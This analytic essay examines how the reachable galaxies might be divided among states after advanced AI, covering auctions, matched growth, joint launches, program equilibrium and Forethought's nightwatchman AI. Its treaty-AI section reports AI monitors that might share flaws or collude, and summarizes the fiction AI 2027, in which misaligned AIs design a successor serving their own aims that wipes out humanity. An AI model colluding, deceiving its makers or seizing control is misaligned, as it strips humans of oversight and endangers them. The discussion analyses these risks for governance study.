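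Such fast changes have little precedent. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) calls large and rapid economic shifts "exceedingly rare". If two economies started at the same size and one grew by 6% a year and the other by 2%, the first would need 58 years to become nine times as large as the second. The danger comes from the growth people expect from advanced AI. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, uses Fearon's theory to argue that commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence.

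### What a galaxy would sell for

A later government could also cancel claims its predecessors had recognised. The researcher Thomas Kwa raised this possibility in a rough estimate of what galaxies would sell for at auction. His weakly held guess is that an average galaxy would cost the equivalent of $250 to $25,000 invested in the stock market today.

The upper figure assumes that all the galaxies together are worth as much as everything people own. Kwa puts the world's total assets at about $500 trillion in early 2026, and dividing that among 20 billion galaxies gives $25,000 each. Counting only the $260 trillion that people could readily invest gives $13,000. At $25,000 each, someone with the world's average wealth of about $60,000 could buy about two and a half galaxies, if their investments kept up with the average until the auction.

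Kwa treats the 20 billion as Milky Way equivalents. If we used Ord's light-output figure of 1 billion instead, the same method would give a price of between $5,000 and $500,000 for a galaxy like ours.

The lower figure is a political judgement. If the galaxies sold for less than about 1% of the world's assets, Kwa expects that whoever held power perhaps 1,000 years later would declare the auction unfair. They might reverse the sales or shoot down the owners' probes. At $250 each, someone with $50 billion could buy 1% of the reachable galaxies, and later generations could plausibly refuse to accept that.

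Fear of a reversal could also make one more likely. A buyer who would pay $10,000 for a galaxy they were sure to keep, but sees only a 2% chance of keeping it, might offer $200, and that low price would make the sale look even more unfair. Kwa says that a price below $250 for a distant galaxy the size of the Milky Way would mean either that almost nobody wanted it or that the market expected the trade to be undone.

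Kwa's commenters mostly disputed the assumption that today's wealth will keep its value. One argued that no fortune lasts without constant attention, and that it tends to pass to its managers or to revolutionaries. Another said that capital earns returns because production needs it, and that someone with a tiny, highly advanced factory and the right instructions might not need old capital. Kwa had allowed for some of this, saying his estimate would fail if most people couldn't invest at the average rate, or if AI took over.

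Another commenter asked how anyone would shoot down probes already travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light. Kwa suggested smaller probes powered by lasers but said he didn't know whether that would work. If it wouldn't work, a reversal is most likely before launch, when a government could refuse to let the owner's probes leave.

The essay *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* treats buying up galaxies as an injustice. It also makes a division less stable, because a sale that concentrates ownership gives everyone else a reason to support a reversal. The parties could prohibit sales, at least before launch. But the shares that look fair to later generations may still differ from those the strongest government will accept now.

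### Keeping the two sides equal

If the danger is that one side will outgrow the other, the most direct remedy is to prevent that. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why rising countries don't give up some of their future strength to reassure their rivals. In his basic model, countries bargain over military resources as well as territory, so a rising country can make its promise believable by giving up the means to break it. The countries in this model never go to war, however large or rapid the shift in power would otherwise have been.

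Chadefaux points to real agreements of this kind, such as limits on missiles and demilitarised zones. One of his examples, from 30 July 1914, is less encouraging. France ordered its troops to withdraw 10 kilometres from the German border, and Germany declared war on it four days later.

Plan A's monitored growth zones apply the same idea. Inspectors wouldn't need to keep the two economies exactly equal. In the example above, China should act early if it expects America's chance of winning to rise from 0.5 to more than 0.7, which would require an American economy 2.3 times the size of China's. If China's economy doubled every year, America's would need to grow by almost 118% a year to reach that size in ten years, or by 102% a year to reach it in a century. Inspectors could overlook a large difference in growth rates if launch was a decade away, but they would have to notice a gap of two percentage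 points if it was a century away.

The inspectors would also have to measure each side's ability to build solar collectors and probes, which could differ greatly between two economies of equal size. Chadefaux's basic model assumes that the resources people fight with are separate from those they enjoy. He names fungibility, the ease of converting one into the other, as a reason why such bargains may fail. A factory that makes medical equipment this year might make probe parts next year. The inspectors would therefore need access to orders, designs and energy use, including at military plants that governments now keep secret.

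The faster-growing country would have to accept slower growth or give away some of its gains, and its voters might object. Chadefaux also finds that such bargaining can fail if one side cares more about the future than the other. A government that expected to lose the next election might trade its country's share of the galaxies for extra growth now.

Powell identifies another way a peaceful arrangement can break down. Even when nobody's strength changes, a country may decide that paying for defence forever is worse than fighting once to remove the threat. Long inspections could create the same temptation, especially if each side also had to keep forces ready in case the inspections failed.

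### Launching together

The parties could instead launch on the same day, before power shifted much, so that neither gained a head start. Each would watch the other's launch sites to confirm that nothing had left early.

A shared launch date doesn't ensure that both sides' probes arrive together if one side's are faster. The parties would have to compare engines and payloads as well as departure times.

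If both sides built and launched the craft together, they could inspect each one during assembly. Each craft would carry both sides' payloads, or the launcher would need a key from each government to fire. This would prevent a surprise launch as long as neither side had another launcher. But one side could secretly keep a copy of the design, and even a 10-gram payload might be enough to start a rival settlement. The government hosting the launcher could also seize it and try to bypass the other side's key.

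A joint programme does little to stop a country that is growing stronger from delaying the launch. If America expected to be twice as strong in three years, it could find technical reasons to postpone in the hope of better terms. A fixed date would make such delays more obvious, but it would also give the parties a reason to launch before they had thought carefully about what to send.

Launching together protects the division from later shifts in power only if later probes can't overtake the first ones. A country that became dominant 50 years after a joint launch could still reach most of the distant galaxies first if engines had kept improving. A joint launch is therefore much more useful once the technology has stopped improving, but by then one side may already be far ahead.

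### Mixing the holdings

If each side took half the sky, a powerful country could defend its half and attack the other. The parties could instead assign alternate stars or galaxies, like the squares on a chessboard, so that each had valuable property within the other's reach. This would also give both sides a similar mix of near and far regions.

Mixing the parties' holdings among the stars can't restrain anyone before launch, because neither side has property there to lose. They would have to mix their holdings in the Solar System first, for example by placing American and Chinese solar collectors in alternating groups. *AI 2040* contains a related idea for computing. The description of *How We Get Through the Singularity Without Losing Control*, an episode of the podcast Buying Into the Singularity, mentions "mutually assured compute destruction" and American data centres that end up in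 Mongolia, presumably because China could easily destroy them there.

Inspectors would need to know who owned each collector and whether its owner could use it as a weapon. They would also have to check that neither side had a reserve elsewhere, because a country with hidden factories on a distant asteroid could accept the loss of its mixed holdings and still win.

Mixed holdings can also make a surprise attack more tempting, because each side's property is within easy reach of the other. Fearon compares countries with a large first-strike advantage to two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back. Both would prefer peace to a gunfight, but neither can trust the other. The prospect of future dealings doesn't solve this, because one of them may not survive to take part.

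Suppose America has a 0.65 chance of winning if it attacks first and a 0.4 chance if China does, and that each would lose the equivalent of a 0.1 share by fighting. America won't accept a share below 0.55, and China won't accept an American share above 0.5, so no division satisfies both, even though both would prefer many divisions to a war. Mixing their holdings helps only if each side could still retaliate after losing everything within the other's reach.

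Whether a division survives also depends on the size of the parcels. In one of Fearon's models, which Powell explains, countries bargain over land that also affects their military strength. They never fight if each small concession changes their odds of winning a war only slightly. Bargaining can break down if a concession includes a mountain pass that would sharply improve the other side's odds. Asteroids could change hands one at a time, but a group of collectors powerful enough to block every rival launch would be like the pass. The parties would have to share control of those collectors or prevent anyone from building them.

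### An AI that carries out the treaty

Governments could also build a joint AI system and give it the power to carry out the division. It would monitor factories, control the launchers and stop anyone who tried to break the agreement. A government that became stronger couldn't use its new strength if the system controlled the relevant weapons.

The AI systems that control nuclear weapons in Plan A leave ordinary policy to people, but they would refuse to launch the weapons for a leader staging a coup. A similar system could refuse a later president's order to send probes into China's half of the sky. This would protect the division from a change of government better than a treaty, which a new government could leave.

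To trust the system, each side would need to confirm that it had learned the agreed rules, that nobody had hidden a back door in it, and that nobody could swap it for another version. Each side would also need to know that the system would still follow the rules once it had enough power to ignore them. Plan A has AI systems from different companies and countries monitor each other during development. This would help catch an insider trying to favour one government, but it could fail if the systems shared a flaw or colluded.

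In one ending of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project, American and Chinese AI systems design a joint successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to enforce a peace treaty. Both systems already have aims that their makers never intended, so they design Consensus-1 to serve a compromise between those aims, and it later wipes out humanity. In the other ending, a misaligned Chinese AI negotiates on its own behalf, and America gives it some resources in deep space in return for its cooperation on Earth.

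*AI 2027* is fiction and doesn't show how likely either outcome is, but it illustrates how a treaty-enforcing AI could move the commitment problem instead of solving it. People would then be the declining side, relying on a much stronger party to keep its word.

Salib and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that a contract between people and AI systems not to destroy each other would be too large for a court to enforce, since after a breach nobody would be left to sue. They propose letting AI systems own property and make ordinary contracts, so that both sides would gain from a long series of small trades and lose the future gains if they fought. This could give an AI a reason to keep the peace while people still had something to offer. It would do much less to protect a division of the galaxies, because that is a single enormous bargain that one side could break without needing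 to trade again.

Forethought says it would probably oppose its own nightwatchmen without strong guarantees that they would enforce only a narrow set of rules. The same standard seems right for a treaty AI on Earth. The two countries could each build a version and require both versions to approve any action, so that one corrupted system couldn't launch alone. But a fault in either version could then block a legitimate launch, and requiring both approvals would offer little protection if the two versions shared a hidden aim.

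### Agents that read each other's code

Moshe Tennenholtz's "Program Equilibrium" (2004) suggests a way for parties to make believable promises without an outside enforcer. Each player writes a program that reads the other player's program before choosing what to do. A simple version waits if the two programs are identical and launches otherwise.

Suppose each side gets 0.5 if both wait and 0.4 if both launch. If only one launches, it gets 0.6 and the other gets nothing. Ordinarily each side does better by launching, whatever the other does, so both launch and get 0.4. If both submit Tennenholtz's program, they wait and get 0.5 each. If one side changes its program to launch, the other launches too, and each gets 0.4.

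Neither party can launch while the other waits, because its decision to launch is visible in its code. The earlier finding that no division would work if a surprise launch gained either side 0.6 therefore no longer applies.

Each side would have to verify that the program it had read controlled every probe the other could launch. A government could publish a genuine program while keeping a second launcher under human command, or replace the program after the other side had committed. Both governments would therefore have to give up control, which raises many of the same difficulties as a treaty AI.

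Comparing code exactly is also fragile because a harmless difference in spacing could start a race. Later work by Barasz and colleagues replaced the comparison with a program that cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate. This allows the programs to differ, but it requires code that can be analyzed mathematically. Today's advanced AI systems are huge collections of learned numbers, and nobody can prove in advance what such a system will do in every important situation.

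Even perfect inspection wouldn't determine each country's share. Tennenholtz shows that programs like these can support many different outcomes, as long as each player gets at least what it could guarantee itself alone. A stronger country could submit a program that would delay launch only if the country received 80% of the galaxies. Alexander expects AI systems representing different countries to settle their conflicts through "incomprehensible economic bargaining", and the country with the weaker AI might not be able to tell whether it got a good deal.

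### Later governments and outsiders

Most of these safeguards work best against another signatory. The table shows how they would fare against other threats before launch.

| Safeguard | A signatory that wants more | A later government | An outsider | The enforcing AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched growth | Strong if inspectors see all relevant industry | Lasts while the government admits inspectors | Weak, and may help outsiders catch up | No enforcing AI needed |
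| Joint launch | Strong if there is no second launcher | Weak until the probes leave | None | No enforcing AI needed |
| Mixed holdings | Depends on retaliation | The new government has the same property at risk | None unless it has holdings too | No enforcing AI needed |
| Treaty AI | Strong if it works as designed | Strong if the government can't replace it | Depends on how much force it controls | None |
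| Readable agents | Strong if the published code controls every probe | Weak if the government can replace the code | None unless outsiders take part | Code inspection may reveal bad aims |

Changes of government are harder to guard against than the simplest models suggest, because those models treat each country as a single person with fixed aims. Powell describes how rival groups within a country can cause an international war if they can't trust each other to share what the country has. Similar distrust could undo a division of space. A president might support an equal split, while the opposition feared that the president's allies would receive all the national claims. If the opposition expected to be shut out permanently, it would have little reason to keep the agreement after winning power. Giving claims directly to citizens could reduce this danger, though a later government might still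 take them back.

Letting future governments change the terms may be safer than preventing them from doing so. The seabed regime survived partly because governments rewrote it in 1994, and a treaty AI that refused every amendment would also protect the mistakes of the people who built it.

Outsiders become more dangerous the longer the signatories wait. Plan A would bring other countries into the agreement as observers and give them a share of the benefits. Alexander thinks this isn't strictly necessary, because no other country could do much with AI. But he warns that chips and methods keep improving, so a dangerous system might eventually run on equipment a university could afford. At that point the two governments could no longer find everyone who might break the deal.

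Matched growth would make the problem worse if it applied only to the signatories. Suppose America and China both limited themselves to doubling every year, while a country 1% as large as either grew by 150% a year. It would catch up with them in about 21 years. They would have to admit it to the agreement on terms it liked or stop its growth by force. The smaller country would then have the same reason to act before they decided as China had in the original example.

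## Can a division be enforced between stars?

Once probes have left, no government on Earth can stop their descendants from taking a galaxy that belongs to someone else. A government can only threaten to punish them afterwards, and that threat is very weak over these distances.

### Why punishment comes too late

Suppose one of B's settlements seizes a galaxy that the agreement gave to A, and A's nearest settlement is 2.5 million light-years away, about as far as Andromeda is from us. The news takes 2.5 million years to reach A. A fleet travelling at 99% of the speed of light then takes slightly longer to make the trip, so B's settlers have about five million years to build defences before it arrives.

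It is also unclear who would send the fleet. Forethought points out that a war might be difficult and take a lot of resources, so whoever controls the galaxies near the theft would rather stay out of it and strengthen their own defences. They would all benefit if the thieves were punished, but each would prefer that someone else did it.

Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires on Earth have held together when messages took up to about three months to arrive, as when ships carried mail from England to Australia. In three months a radio signal travels a quarter of a light-year, roughly one-seventeenth of the way to the nearest star. Nobody knows how quickly an empire would break up if messages took longer.

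Delay also undermines ordinary trade. For example, Earl might make hedonium for Andy, who lives in Andromeda, in return for Andy making copies of Earl. If Andy cheats, Earl can't find out for about two million years. Neighbours on Earth often keep their bargains because a cheat loses the other side's business, and we can calculate how long the delay can be before that threat stops working.

Suppose Andy gives up 1 unit of value a year to run the copies, and gets 2 units a year from Earl's hedonium. If he runs the copies, he gains 1 unit a year for as long as the trade lasts. If he only pretends to run them, he gains 2 units a year, but only until Earl finds out and ends the trade. If the risk of the trade ending for some other reason is the same every year, Andy does better by being honest only if the trade has at least an even chance of lasting long enough for Earl to find out about any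 cheating.

With a 1% risk each year, the threat would work only if Earl found out within 69 years, so it could deter cheating between stars a few dozen light-years apart. If finding out took two million years, the yearly risk would have to be below about 1 in 2.9 million. A settlement that respects its neighbour's galaxies only because it fears losing its own would need to be just as patient.

### How far agreement could spread

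Punishment would matter less if all the settlers accepted the same rules. Forgan (2016), in *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques*, modelled how far shared rules could spread through the Milky Way. He was testing the idea that we have never heard from aliens because they have all agreed to leave us alone, an agreement that a single dissenter could ruin by sending us one message.

Forgan placed civilisations at random in a ring between about 20,000 and 33,000 light-years from the centre of the galaxy, and gave each a random starting date and lifespan. The earliest founded a group. A later civilisation could join if the founder's signal would have reached its home planet before it emerged, so that it grew up with the group's rules. The two also had to exist at the right times to communicate. Civilisations that couldn't join formed groups of their own.

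Forgan ran the model 30 times for each set of assumptions, and it usually produced several groups, which he calls cliques. When civilisations lasted 100,000 years on average and their starting dates had a standard deviation of 100 million years, practically every civilisation was alone until there were more than 300 of them. When the standard deviation was reduced to a million years, there were still about three groups with more than 1,000 civilisations. He concludes that a single club would require all the civilisations to last much longer than a million years and to emerge close together in time.

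One very old civilisation couldn't unite the galaxy by itself. Forgan's earlier paper, *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony* (2011), adds that the rules would have to pass from each civilisation to the next without a break.

Settlers from Earth would have an advantage over Forgan's aliens because they could all learn the rules before they left. That is a good reason to agree on a division before launch. But Forgan also warns that a clique may abandon treaties it once valued, as its membership changes or its environment puts it under pressure. His model doesn't include this, and sharing an origin wouldn't protect settlers from it.

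Existing law gives governments little control over distant settlers. *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (Haqq-Misra, 2023) considers how the Outer Space Treaty would apply to missions to other stars. The treaty makes governments responsible for the "authorization and continuing supervision" of private missions, and lets states visit and inspect each other's installations. A government can authorise a launch, but it can't closely supervise a craft whose reports arrive years late. Haqq-Misra thinks that sending an inspector to another star may be infeasible, and that the communication delay may force missions to make some decisions themselves.

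He also draws three lessons from agreements on Earth, which he calls a working hypothesis: spacefaring states will resist any new organisation with authority over them, some will refuse compulsory sharing of resources, and too few will join any new space treaty for it to matter. If he is right, an advance division might fail long before anyone needed to enforce it among the stars.

The Space Review's *Astropolitics and the post-Earth economy* suggests that law in space will increasingly work through the services that settlers rely on. A station that broke the rules might lose its insurance or its right to dock, and an embargo might be imposed by letting access keys expire. This sounds plausible for stations near the Moon, which need supplies and customers. But a settlement with its own factories and a galaxy's worth of energy might need nothing from outside, so threatening to cut it off would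 have no effect.

### What a defender can hold

If nobody else will help, owners have to be able to protect themselves. Defence dominance, meaning that holding a star system takes far fewer resources than conquering it, would make this possible. Sandberg treats owners as safe because they could turn their resources into energy and let it dissipate, so an invader would spend resources on the attack and gain nothing.

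Suppose a galaxy is worth V, an attack costs k, and the owner can destroy a fraction d of the galaxy before losing control. An invader who wants the resources gains only if

(1 − d)·V > k

If an attack uses resources worth a tenth of the galaxy's value, the owner must be able to destroy nine-tenths of the galaxy to remove the profit. If the owner could destroy only half, the invader would still gain four-tenths of the galaxy's original value. Owners' safety therefore depends on how quickly they could destroy their own stars, which nobody knows.

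The owner's threat to burn the galaxy also has to be believable. Once an invasion is close to succeeding, burning the galaxy gains the owner nothing. If the invader offered to leave the owner a tenth of it in return for surrender, an owner who cared only about resources would accept. Sandberg also makes an exception for invaders who want something other than resources. Someone who attacks a galaxy to stop torture there, or to eliminate a rival, may be satisfied if the owner destroys it.

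Even a strong defence protects only occupied systems, and in an advance division every claim starts out empty. A galaxy a billion light-years away would stay empty for at least a billion years, even if its owner launched a probe on the day the division was agreed. The defender's advantage would go to whoever arrived first.

### A nightwatchman on every probe

Sandberg concludes that the ability to enforce coordination disappears over large distances, so bad initial rules could waste a great deal. The nightwatchman proposal is meant to solve this by sending enforcement along with the settlers. It is named after the philosopher Robert Nozick's idea of a state that only protects people and their property and enforces contracts.

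*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes the idea. Its author learned after writing it that Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple had been thinking about something very similar in 2022. *AI 2040*'s space supplement briefly mentions a version for probes, and Forethought works it out in more detail.

Every probe leaving the Solar System would carry a nightwatchman. Forethought says this is slightly stricter than necessary, because a probe that is very slow or can't copy itself poses no threat, but nobody yet knows exactly which probes could go without one. The first probe that could win a race has to carry one, because settlers might outrun or overpower a nightwatchman that left later. Launches might therefore have to wait until people had agreed on the design and the rules.

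At the destination, the nightwatchman would keep enough power to defeat anyone else in the colony. It would monitor industry and any new superintelligence that the settlers built, to ensure that the new system either shared its aims or couldn't interfere. Its weapons could conflict with current law. Haqq-Misra notes that, on a strict reading, the Outer Space Treaty bans weapons of any kind beyond Earth orbit.

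No probe could leave the colony without a copy of the nightwatchman, so the rules would spread as far as the settlers did. The nightwatchman would also stop probes that broke any rules against wasteful racing.

The rules would protect property and forbid anyone to destroy the universe or create suffering on an astronomical scale. The ban on destroying the universe refers to speculative dangers such as vacuum decay, in which a disturbance makes empty space collapse into a more stable state and the collapse spreads at the speed of light, destroying everything it reaches. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25% chance that a technologically mature civilisation could trigger vacuum decay deliberately. The settlers would decide anything the rules didn't cover.

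Nightwatchmen could enforce contracts. If Earl and Andy both opted in, Andy's nightwatchman would check that Andy's computers were running the promised copies of Earl, and would make Andy run them if they weren't. Earl could then rely on the bargain from the start, without waiting for news from Andromeda. Forethought also suggests, more tentatively, that nightwatchmen could collect taxes for public goods such as scientific research.

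Nightwatchmen would accept new rules from legitimate authorities, for example after a universal vote or the discovery of a new danger. But messages from the centre will eventually be unable to reach the most distant settlements. Forethought expects that few warnings about new dangers will be needed, because most of the science should be finished before settlers leave.

Updating a division could cause disputes long before the parties lose contact. If Earth transferred a galaxy from A to B, B's nearby settlements might get the message a million years before A's. The two sides' nightwatchmen would then be using different maps, and each could treat the other side's settlers as thieves. The parties could avoid this by fixing the map before launch, or by delaying each change until the message had had time to reach everyone affected.

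**Switching off.** If the nightwatchmen shut down only after the galaxies had drifted too far apart for anyone to reach another's claim, the division would no longer need enforcing. Forethought thinks the vast majority of lives might be lived after this point, without surveillance. But nothing would then stop somebody from causing enormous suffering inside an isolated galaxy.

### An attempted seizure

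Suppose two galaxies are 100 million light-years from Earth and 500,000 light-years from each other, and the agreement gives the eastern one to A and the western one to B. If A's probe travels at 0.99c and B's at 0.999c, B's arrives about 910,000 years earlier, ignoring the expansion of the universe. B's settlers could then cross to the eastern galaxy in about 500,000 years and have roughly 400,000 years to fortify it before A's probe arrived.

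Under the nightwatchman scheme, the attempt might go like this:

1. B's settlers start building a launcher. Their nightwatchman monitors large factories and power supplies, so it notices.
2. It compares the planned destination with the map of claims it brought from Earth, and blocks the launch.
3. The settlers name a false destination, one of B's own galaxies that lies in roughly the same direction. The nightwatchman lets this probe leave with a copy of itself on board.
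4. The settlers' software on the probe tries to stop in the eastern galaxy. The copy prevents it from building anything there.
5. Back in the western galaxy, the settlers try to build a superintelligence that could overpower the nightwatchman. It has been monitoring their computers since they arrived, and shuts the project down.

None of this requires a message to Earth or to A, and A's probe finds its galaxy empty.

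It would be harder to know what to do if A's probe never arrived, perhaps because it hit a grain of dust. B's settlers might see no sign of activity in the eastern galaxy long after the probe was due, but asking Earth would take 200 million years. If the rules didn't cover this case, the nightwatchman would keep the galaxy empty for as long as it operated. The agreement could let neighbours in after a fixed delay, much as governments can lose a satellite position they haven't used within seven years. The delay would have to be long enough for A to send a replacement, and the rules would have to ensure that B couldn't gain by sabotaging A's probe.

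If the nightwatchman works, the earlier condition for waiting, q·s ≥ r, is much easier to meet. A party's trust in the agreement, q, then depends on whether every nightwatchman works as promised, and no longer on trusting the other side's descendants for the next few billion years.

### How reliable the nightwatchmen must be

Forethought asks for 100% reliability, though a footnote relaxes this slightly, to an expected number of failures far below one across every civilisation and the whole future. The reachable universe has something like 10²² stars. If each star had its own nightwatchman and we accepted a 1% chance that any of them would ever fail, each one could have at most about a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of ever failing.

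A division could work with much less reliable guards if preventing theft were their only job. The table compares the three prohibitions.

| Prohibition | What the nightwatchman has to monitor | What one failure could cost |
|---|---|---|
| Taking others' claims | Launchers and the power supplies for them | Empty systems that the thieves reach first |
| Destroying the universe | Experiments that might trigger something like vacuum decay | Everything that the destruction can reach |
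| Astronomical suffering | What is running on large computers | The suffering in that colony and any it founds |

Suppose one nightwatchman in a million failed, and each rogue colony took 100 empty systems before it reached occupied ones. Rogue colonies would then hold about one system in 10,000. The rightful owners would have a grievance, but the division as a whole would survive. The extreme standard is needed for the second prohibition, because a single colony that triggered vacuum decay could destroy everyone within reach.

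These figures depend on failures being independent. If all the nightwatchmen were identical, one bug could affect every settlement at once. Forethought accepts that this would be a serious problem, because the nightwatchmen would have power over every settlement. It proposes using several very different designs that enforce the same rules, although more designs also raise the chance that at least one is flawed.

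The value of that answer depends on the type of failure. Suppose every design has an independent 1% chance of a serious flaw. With one design, there is a 1% chance that every colony is affected. With ten designs, each guarding a tenth of the colonies, the chance that at least one is flawed rises to 9.6%, but each flaw affects only a tenth of the colonies. Using ten designs is better for protecting property, since the average loss is the same and losing everything becomes extremely unlikely. But it is much worse for preventing vacuum decay, because one flawed design could be enough to allow it.

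### Surveillance and bad rules

The nightwatchman would also have to watch people closely. Forethought thinks it might need to monitor every large industrial facility in each star system, and accepts that this would make the future worse for people who value privacy or self-government. It quotes the investor Peter Thiel, who described outer space as "a limitless possibility for escape from world politics", but people could not escape a government that travelled on every probe.

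Forethought replies that enforcement could be narrow, with strict surveillance only for the worst dangers. A few people avoiding their taxes wouldn't matter much, but any experiment that might cause vacuum decay would need extremely close monitoring. Forethought admits that nobody should trust today's governments with such power, because technology designed to find terrorists can also find political dissidents. But it expects that people will eventually be able to build AI systems that provably look only for what the rules prohibit.

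But monitoring only large facilities may not be enough to protect property. Sending a 10-gram seed of the kind MacAskill and Moorhouse thought possible to a nearby galaxy at 0.99c, with enough fuel to brake on arrival, would take at least 8 × 10¹⁶ joules even with a perfect engine. A one-gigawatt power station produces that much in about two and a half years. For a launch at half the speed of light, fast enough to reach a neighbouring star, the station would need less than three days. Real launches would need more energy, but the nightwatchman might still have to watch facilities far smaller than a swarm of solar collectors.

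Another objection is that people might give the nightwatchmen the wrong rules. Rules that covered too much and were hard to change could prevent moral progress, but somebody would find a way around rules that covered too little or were easy to change. Forethought replies that people should finalise the rules only after careful reflection, and that its proposal may involve close to the least lock-in that would avoid catastrophe. It mentions the alternative of giving each star system an immensely wise AI that makes all the important decisions, which would leave settlers with much less freedom.

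The rules against suffering would be especially hard to write. According to the space supplement, as quoted by a reader in the Alignment Forum discussion *AI 2040 Plan A*, defining the exact limits of prohibitions such as those on torture and slavery might take considerable thought by an advanced superintelligence. One of the problems the supplement lists is deciding what counts as a negative experience. Property rules would be simpler, since they mainly need a map and a way to handle disputes. Parties who wanted only to prevent theft could start with property rules, but they would lose the chance to ban torture everywhere before anyone leaves.

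The Space Review asks who would audit a system that decides whether a claim is valid, and who could appeal if its data were wrong. In the example of the missing probe, the only nearby authority B's settlers could appeal to would be the nightwatchman that had ruled against them.

### Could anyone trust one?

Forethought's support depends on strong guarantees that no one in 2026 can give, even for AI systems much weaker than a superintelligence. Engineers can prove mathematically that certain small programs meet their specifications, because people wrote those programs line by line and can state exactly what they should do. Nobody can do the same for today's advanced AI models, and nobody has a precise definition of astronomical suffering to use in a proof. Developers therefore rely heavily on tests, which can't cover every situation. To show by testing alone that a nightwatchman had less than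 a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of failing, they would need more than 10²⁴ trials, each as long as its working life. The chip tracing that Astral Codex Ten describes wouldn't provide these guarantees either, because knowing where a chip is doesn't show what an AI running on it will do. Forethought says that perfect reliability isn't achievable today, and places its hopes in backups, error correction and formally verified software.

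A reader of Forethought's piece on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested a trial inside the Solar System first. Instead of receiving a share of the universe at once, people would get about ten times their present resources, then ten times more, with time to see what went wrong at each stage. The reader estimates that it would take about seven more steps before everyone had their share of the Sun's output. The trial could include nightwatchmen. If one failed, people elsewhere in the Solar System could find out within hours and might still be able to stop it. But a trial lasting a few centuries would provide much less evidence about how a nightwatchman would behave after a million years alone with its settlers.

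## Who should hold the claims?

A nightwatchman would enforce whatever map of claims it carried, so people on Earth would have to decide who held each claim. Philosophers have argued for more than 300 years about how anyone comes to own something that nobody owned before. They nearly always had land in mind, but some of their answers can be applied to galaxies.

### Owning what nobody has touched

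John Locke gave the best-known answer in his *Two Treatises of Government* (1689). He argued that people own their labour, so someone who farms unowned land mixes their labour with it and makes it theirs. But he said the farmer must leave enough land of the same quality for others, a condition philosophers call Locke's proviso, and mustn't take more than they can use before it spoils.

Under Locke's rule that labor creates ownership, a map drawn on Earth gives nobody title to another galaxy, because nobody has worked there. Settlers would earn title by arriving and building, which gives them a reason to race. Locke's proviso that enough be left for others wouldn't restrain the first settler, who would leave billions of galaxies, but it would rule out probes that copied themselves until nothing was left. His limit on waste gives odd results for stars, which shine whether or not anyone collects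 their light. A settler who burned through a galaxy quickly might be wasting less, in Locke's sense, than one who kept it for later.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick questioned Locke's idea that people come to own what they mix their labour with, asking whether an astronaut who cleared a patch of Mars would own the patch, the planet or the whole uninhabited universe. He kept a weaker version of Locke's proviso, under which people may take something if this leaves nobody worse off than if everyone had remained free to use it.

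Suppose A's probes can reach 100 galaxies, B could have used 30 of them, and C has no probes. If A takes all 100, it owes B compensation for the 30 and owes C nothing. Most of humanity is in C's position. C's claim gets stronger if we look further ahead, since C might have built probes within a thousand years, but the claim still depends on what C could have done for itself.

Left-libertarians agree with Nozick that people own themselves, but think natural resources belong to everyone in some equal way. In *An Essay on Rights* (1994), Hillel Steiner argues that each person has a right to an equal share of the value of those resources. Anyone who takes more owes the difference to a global fund, which pays everyone equally. A could then have every galaxy if it paid for them. At the top of Thomas Kwa's guessed price range, the payment would come to about $60,000 for each person alive.

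If the claims are sold when A is the only party close to having probes, nobody will bid much against it, and A could buy the universe cheaply just before it becomes useful. A rent that rose with the galaxies' value would be fairer, but no government could collect it from another galaxy.

Peter Vallentyne describes another version of left-libertarianism, which gives people equal opportunities for a good life. Someone with a painful illness would get more than an equal share of resources to compensate. How this version would divide the universe depends on whether people can ever have enough. If one galaxy gives anyone all the opportunity they could use, this version hardly limits who gets the rest. If every extra galaxy adds more years of life, this version requires something close to equal shares.

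Locke and Nozick favour giving claims to whoever reaches a region, while left-libertarians favour equal shares for everyone. None of them gives a share to a state simply because it is a state.

### Shares for states

States control the launch sites, though, so a division that ignored them would probably never take effect. They could receive equal shares, or shares in proportion to their population or power.

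If the 193 members of the United Nations received equal numbers of galaxies, each would have about 104 million. Tuvalu, with roughly 10,000 people, would get about 10,000 galaxies per citizen, and India would get one for every 14 citizens. The Foresight Institute, which promotes new technologies, has published a similar complaint about radio frequencies, that giving every country an equal slot hands small nations a lot of bandwidth to sell and raises the problem of "who counts as equal". Equal shares also reward countries for splitting up, since the break-up of the Soviet Union would have turned one share into 15.

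Shares by population are fairer to Indians, but the two countries most likely to have probes would probably reject them. The United States has about 4% of the world's people and China about 17%. In the earlier example with square-root values, each of two evenly matched powers would rather race than accept less than a quarter.

Allocating shares according to power would satisfy them, but it would encourage the jockeying for power described earlier and give most of the world almost nothing.

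A compromise is to give each leading power the least it would accept and divide the rest equally among everyone alive. In the same example, America and China would each get a quarter of the galaxies, and the other half would provide 1.25 galaxies per person. If value were linear in galaxies and racing reduced each side's expected value by 0.1, each power would need 0.4 of the galaxies, which would leave half a galaxy per person. This is roughly the most a division can give everyone else before the strongest countries reject it, though the two governments would prefer to keep some of that share.

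The powers that walk away may be ones nobody wants to reward. In August 2026, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum worried that a deal like the one in *AI 2040* could give a dictator arbitrary power over as many as 10⁵² future people. China might receive a fraction of the universe, perhaps in proportion to its population, and do whatever it liked there. The writer found this frightening even if those people had lives worth living, and felt that anyone with empathy for them should too.

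The same writer admitted having no better plan. Leaving out a dictatorship that can build probes gives it a strong reason to launch. Enforced limits on what anyone may do with a galaxy would prevent the worst cruelty, but they wouldn't give the inhabitants a vote. The parties could assign China's share to individual Chinese citizens, though a government that controls its citizens could tell them what to do with their galaxies.

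### Shares for people, and for their copies

Equal shares per person come closest to what left-libertarians want, and governments would not get a larger share by growing stronger before the count. Some people still object to who would receive the shares. In the comments on *AI 2040 Plan A*, one reader doubted that it was wise to give large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists and secular fanatics. Another replied that the obvious alternative was an all-out war of ideas for the future, and that after centuries of fighting over religion, agreeing to live and let live had worked better than most other deals. The second reader also suggested enforcing a right to leave, which would help someone born into a fanatical settlement only if they could reach somewhere else to live.

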